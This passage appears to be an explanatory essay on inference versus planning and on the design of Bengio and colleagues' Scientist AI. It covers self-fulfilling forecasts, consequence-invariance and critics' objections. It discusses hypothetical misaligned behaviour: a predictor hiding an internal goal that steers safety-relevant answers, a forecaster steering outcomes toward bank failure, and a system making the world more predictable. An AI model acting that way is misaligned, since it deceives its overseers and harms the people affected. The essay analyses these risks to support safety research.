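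*Amortized inference* does the minimization in advance, during training. To train a network on the coin problem, a program can repeatedly pick one of the three biases at random, simulate two tosses and show the network the result. The penalty is −ln of the probability that the network gives to the bias actually used. Among the simulations that produce two heads, 68.8 per cent come from the coin with a bias of 0.8, so the average penalty is lowest when the network gives that bias a probability of 0.688. After training, the network answers in one pass, with no scoring step programmed into it.

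Some search may remain. Bengio and colleagues compare training a generator of theories to mapping a mountain range with only an altimeter, since the learner can miss a whole mountain if it never lands on it. They also propose adding computation when the network is in use, similar to AlphaGo's tree search, so that it can generate explanations to refine its first estimate.

Experiments can help determine what a network keeps of a slow procedure. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) says that a network has internalized a procedure if it gives the same outputs in less time. One example is AlphaGo Zero, which absorbed the results of a computationally intensive search over moves into its weights. In the paper's own experiments, transformers learned to keep a running total that starts again from zero at a fixed number. They first wrote down every intermediate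 total, and the researchers then removed these totals step by step during training.

With a fixed number of weights, wide networks internalized the procedure more reliably than deep ones. This counts against the idea that the layers carry out the written steps one after another. Accuracy on unusual inputs also tended to fall as the written steps disappeared. A network can therefore match a slow procedure on familiar inputs by taking a shortcut. If the procedure was a search, we can't assume the network still searches.

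### Treating the best action as a fact to infer

*Planning as inference* instead describes search as inference. Suppose an agent can choose action A, with a reward of 2, or action B, with a reward of 0. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews a method that adds an imaginary yes-or-no event, called optimality, whose probability given an action is exp(r), where r is the reward. A probability can't exceed 1, so we first subtract 2 from both rewards, which leaves their difference unchanged. The probability of optimality is then exp(0) = 1 for A and exp(−2) ≈ 0.135 for B.

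If both actions start with a prior probability of one half and the event occurred, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 0.881 and B a probability of 0.119. These are the softmax probabilities for rewards of 2 and 0. Multiplying the rewards by 10 raises the probability of A to 0.999999998, and choosing the best action is the limiting case of this inference as the multiplier grows.

The method extends to plans with many steps. The posterior probability of a sequence of states and actions is proportional to the probability of those events in the world times exp(total reward). If the result of every action is certain, the most probable sequence is the one with the highest total reward, so finding the best explanation and finding the best plan are the same calculation. Levine describes an algorithm that works backwards from the last step and computes, for each state and action, the probability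 that everything from there on is optimal. The logarithms of these probabilities behave like the values that planners usually compute, but with a "soft" maximum instead of the ordinary one. For options worth 2 and 0, the soft maximum is ln(e² + 1), or about 2.13.

The objection also applies to a definition of search as planning, because planning can be described as updating on evidence just as well as inference can be described as minimizing a loss.

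Translating search into inference goes wrong when outcomes are random. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives a reward of 5 with probability 0.1 and −5 with probability 0.9. The gamble's average reward is −4, but its average exp(r) is 14.8, compared with 2.7 for the safe action. Conditioning on optimality therefore gives the gamble a probability of 0.85. Levine points out that this makes an agent seek risks.

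The reason is that the imaginary event is evidence about luck as well as the action. If everything went well and the agent gambled, the gamble almost certainly paid off. Bayes' rule raises the probability of that from 0.1 to 0.9996. But an agent can choose only its action. Levine's remedy is a form of variational inference that changes the policy without changing how the world works, and the probability of gambling then falls to 0.007. To plan correctly, we have to mark which variables the agent controls, because Bayes' rule doesn't identify them.

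*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) finds another shortcoming in this framing. An agent that doesn't yet know how its surroundings work has to consider what it will learn from its actions as well as the reward they will earn. The paper starts from Thompson sampling, which draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true.

Suppose one machine tosses our coin and pays one pound for heads, and another pays one pound with a known probability of 0.6. Thompson sampling chooses the coin machine whenever it draws a bias of 0.8, which happens 68.8 per cent of the time. The two activities are easy to tell apart here, because past tosses determine the weight of each bias, while expected winnings determine the choice of machine.

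### What the score depends on

Inference and planning can't be separated just by saying that one considers hypotheses and the other considers actions. Planning as inference treats an action as a hypothesis about which action the agent took, given that things went well. Stating a hypothesis can also be an action, since a patient who hears a doctor's diagnosis may start a treatment or change a will.

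The two kinds of score differ in their source. The coin's score of 0.64 comes from two tosses that someone saw, and it would be the same if nobody ever heard the result of the calculation. Action A's score depends on what A would bring about. Planning as inference hides this difference by conditioning on an event that nobody has observed. It treats the agent's desire for a good outcome as an observation that the outcome was good. If "evidence" means only what someone has observed, the two kinds of score are distinct again.

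Some scores measure a theory's simplicity or how little computation it takes to apply, rather than its fit to the evidence or its predicted effects. Bengio and colleagues want simpler theories to have higher prior probabilities, as simpler devices do in Orseau and colleagues' calculation. Bengio and colleagues also expect a system with limited computing power to favour theories that take less computation to apply. For large molecules, it would favour approximations from chemistry over the equations of quantum physics. Neither score depends on what happens after someone announces the theory.

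It is therefore more useful to divide systems by whether their scores depend on the effects of giving the output, as a route planner's do and an image classifier's don't. This division doesn't match the one between search and inference, since the scoring loop and variational inference both search, but neither scores its candidates by their effects. Nor does a search through a million theories of how criminals plan robberies, provided that the theories are scored against past robberies.

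### Choosing an experiment

After the two heads, someone who wants to know the coin's bias could toss it again or read a stamp on its rim that shows whether it is fair. The remaining uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 1.08 bits. On average, reading the stamp would remove 0.84 bits and another toss only 0.09. A program that recommends reading the stamp has compared two actions by their effects, but only their effects on what we know.

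Bengio and colleagues want their system to help with research by training a generator to propose experiments, with higher probability for those expected to yield more information. To estimate how much information an experiment would yield, the system would repeatedly draw an experiment, a theory from its posterior, and an outcome that the theory predicts. People would then carry out the experiments, and Bengio and colleagues present this as a way to do science without an AI agent.

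By the division just described, though, the generator does select its outputs for their effects, since it scores each proposal by how much we would learn if someone followed it. It seems more accurate to call it a planner with a narrow aim. Bengio and colleagues propose some of the precautions a planner would need. They would screen the proposals for danger and exclude experiments that tamper with the source of the information.

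The choice of score matters here. A program scored on the accuracy of its later forecasts could do very well by recommending that we swap our coin for one with two heads, because every later toss would then be easy to predict. We would learn nothing about the original coin. Bengio and colleagues warn more generally that a system maximizing its long-term accuracy might find ways to make the world more predictable.

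### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can affect what it predicts, even if nobody chose it for its effects. Suppose a bank will fail with probability 0.2 if the published probability of failure is below 0.5. If the published figure is 0.5 or more, frightened depositors withdraw their money and the probability of failure rises to 0.99. Either 0.2 or 0.99 would be correct if published, so evidence about the bank's accounts cannot determine which one to publish.

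Now suppose that training penalizes each forecast by −ln of the probability it gave to whatever happened after publication. The average penalty is 0.500 for a forecast of 0.2 and 0.056 for a forecast of 0.99. Training would favour the forecast that ruins the bank, because a ruined bank is easier to predict. The score depends on the effects of the output, even though the loss measures only accuracy and nobody gave the system a goal about banks.

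In other cases, no published forecast can be right. If a traffic warning keeps drivers at home, the probability of a jam might be 0.8 when the published forecast is below 0.5 and 0.2 otherwise. The closest forecast is 0.5, which is off by 0.3.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) deal with such cases by separating the predictor from the decision to publish. The predictor learns to answer questions of the form "What is the probability of failure if we publish q?" A different program, the *scaffold*, then looks for a value of q for which the predictor's answer is also q. If there are several, it chooses by a written rule, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. For the bank, that rule would select 0.2. The scaffold still chooses an output for its effects, but people can read the code that makes the choice.

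An honest predictor responds to the effects of its forecasts in one sense. If depositors became calmer, its answer to the question about publishing 0.99 would change, because the truth would have changed. The procedure that Kenton and colleagues use to find agents might therefore flag it. The narrower question for safety is whether, when several forecasts would all be correct, the system favours one because of what it would bring about.

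### How Scientist AI separates inference from agency

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues say that dangerous agency requires intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. They want their Scientist AI to keep the intelligence, act only by reporting probabilities, and have no goals. It would have a world model that generates theories and an inference machine that answers questions by averaging over those theories.

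They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. By this definition, a classifier trained in the standard way to give the right labels high probability is not goal-directed, although its training minimizes a loss. A classifier that counts mistakes on one label double is goal-directed, because it has a preference. The definition is right not to include a system merely because a loss is involved. But a doubled weight can affect the outputs without any forecast of their effects, so the definition also includes systems that don't cause worry.

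In the 2026 version, the main restriction is on training. Training may not reward, penalize, rank or select predictors because of the consequences of releasing their answers, though it can still teach a predictor to answer questions about consequences. The data are fixed in advance, and even choosing between saved copies of the predictor based on their accuracy after release would break the rule.

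Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version, *consequence-invariance*, and illustrate it with a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step. The published probability of an upward step becomes the real one, as long as it lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in that range is correct, so a forecaster could steer the number by choosing which correct forecast to publish. For example, forecasting 0.75 when the number is below 10 and 0.25 when it is above 10 would drive it towards 10.

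A predictor is consequence-invariant if swapping futures that the prior treats alike changes its answers only by the same swap. In this example, up and down are mirror images, so a forecaster that gives 0.75 at 5 has to give 0.25 at −5. The one that steers towards 10 gives 0.75 at both, so it fails. A forecaster that steers towards 0 passes, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit of the test. They prove that the exact posterior always passes. A half-trained predictor probably won't, so they require only that training treat a predictor and its mirror image alike.

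The training loss is lowest only at the posterior. This partly answers the worry that the predictor would become more of an optimizer as its predictions improved, because a predictor that reached the minimum couldn't change its answers to serve another aim. However, the loss doesn't determine the answers to some questions. If we ask about the coin "given that the bias is 0.9", computing the posterior means dividing zero by zero, and every answer gives the same loss. The 2025 paper treats such contradictory questions as a danger for that reason.

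The system could also pick up goals from the text it learns from. The designers therefore want to record "someone wrote X" separately from "X is true", so that the system treats a person's wishes as facts to explain. In support, *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the idea, cites Anthropic's finding that training AI systems on text that mentions bad behaviour made them more likely to reproduce it.

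### What the critics dispute

The 2025 paper suggested asking the AI for predictions about an imagined world in which its answer has no influence. Critics replied that people want forecasts in order to act on them, so these predictions describe the wrong world. This is a strong objection to relying on such predictions alone. The 2026 design addresses most of it by having the AI predict what would happen if a particular answer were released.

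A more difficult objection concerns learned optimizers. Training that never rewards effects could still produce a network that internally selects its answers for their effects, much as Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent could learn to seek red objects instead of doors. Bengio and colleagues answer with a bound:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small.

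The case for a small R is that a serious disaster would take many coordinated errors. If a plot needed 100 estimates of harm to be too low, and each independently had a one-half chance of being too low, all 100 would be too low about once in 10³⁰ cases. Bengio likewise argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. But a single internal goal could cause all the errors together, in which case they would not be independent.

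The 2026 paper replies that the pattern of errors has to be rare among predictors with the same loss, whatever causes it, and that no training signal favours it. This helps, but an accurate predictor has to model people who plan and deceive, so it already contains much of what a planner needs. The main question is how often training would lead the predictor to apply that machinery to its own outputs, and counting possible patterns of answers doesn't answer it. The paper accepts that experiments could refute a claim that R is small but couldn't certify one. It also leaves open the possibility that an optimizer hidden in the weights gives coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

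The 2025 paper gives another reason to expect honest networks. A network with too little capacity for its task would have to give up some accuracy to make room for secret planning. This argument is plausible while capacity is scarce, but planning abilities that also improve predictions would use little extra capacity.

All of these arguments allow the predictor to use search. The 2026 design includes a component, the *Explainer*, that proposes explanations for the predictor to evaluate and average over. A network that searched through proofs or theories internally would be equally acceptable. The safety argument instead requires that nothing select the predictor's answers for the effects of giving them. People can check much of this for the training process by reading its code and data, but to check the trained network they would have to know what its internal scores measure.

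Even a predictor that meets this requirement can supply an agent with plans. If someone asks which steps a company took, given that its profits doubled within a year, an accurate posterior will give more probability to steps that tend to double profits, just as conditioning on optimality gives more probability to actions with high rewards. The predictor doesn't choose its answer for the effects that giving it will have, but a program that carries out the steps, reports the results and asks again is an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe this route and warn that sampling probable plans could bring back some of the dangers of maximizing a reward. They propose a guardrail, a second copy of the system that estimates the harm an answer could do and blocks it if the risk is too high.

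*AI Safety* (2026) recommends supplementing the predictor's own assessments with independent checks on the whole system. LawZero says the 2026 argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on it. LawZero is now working on such agentic systems.
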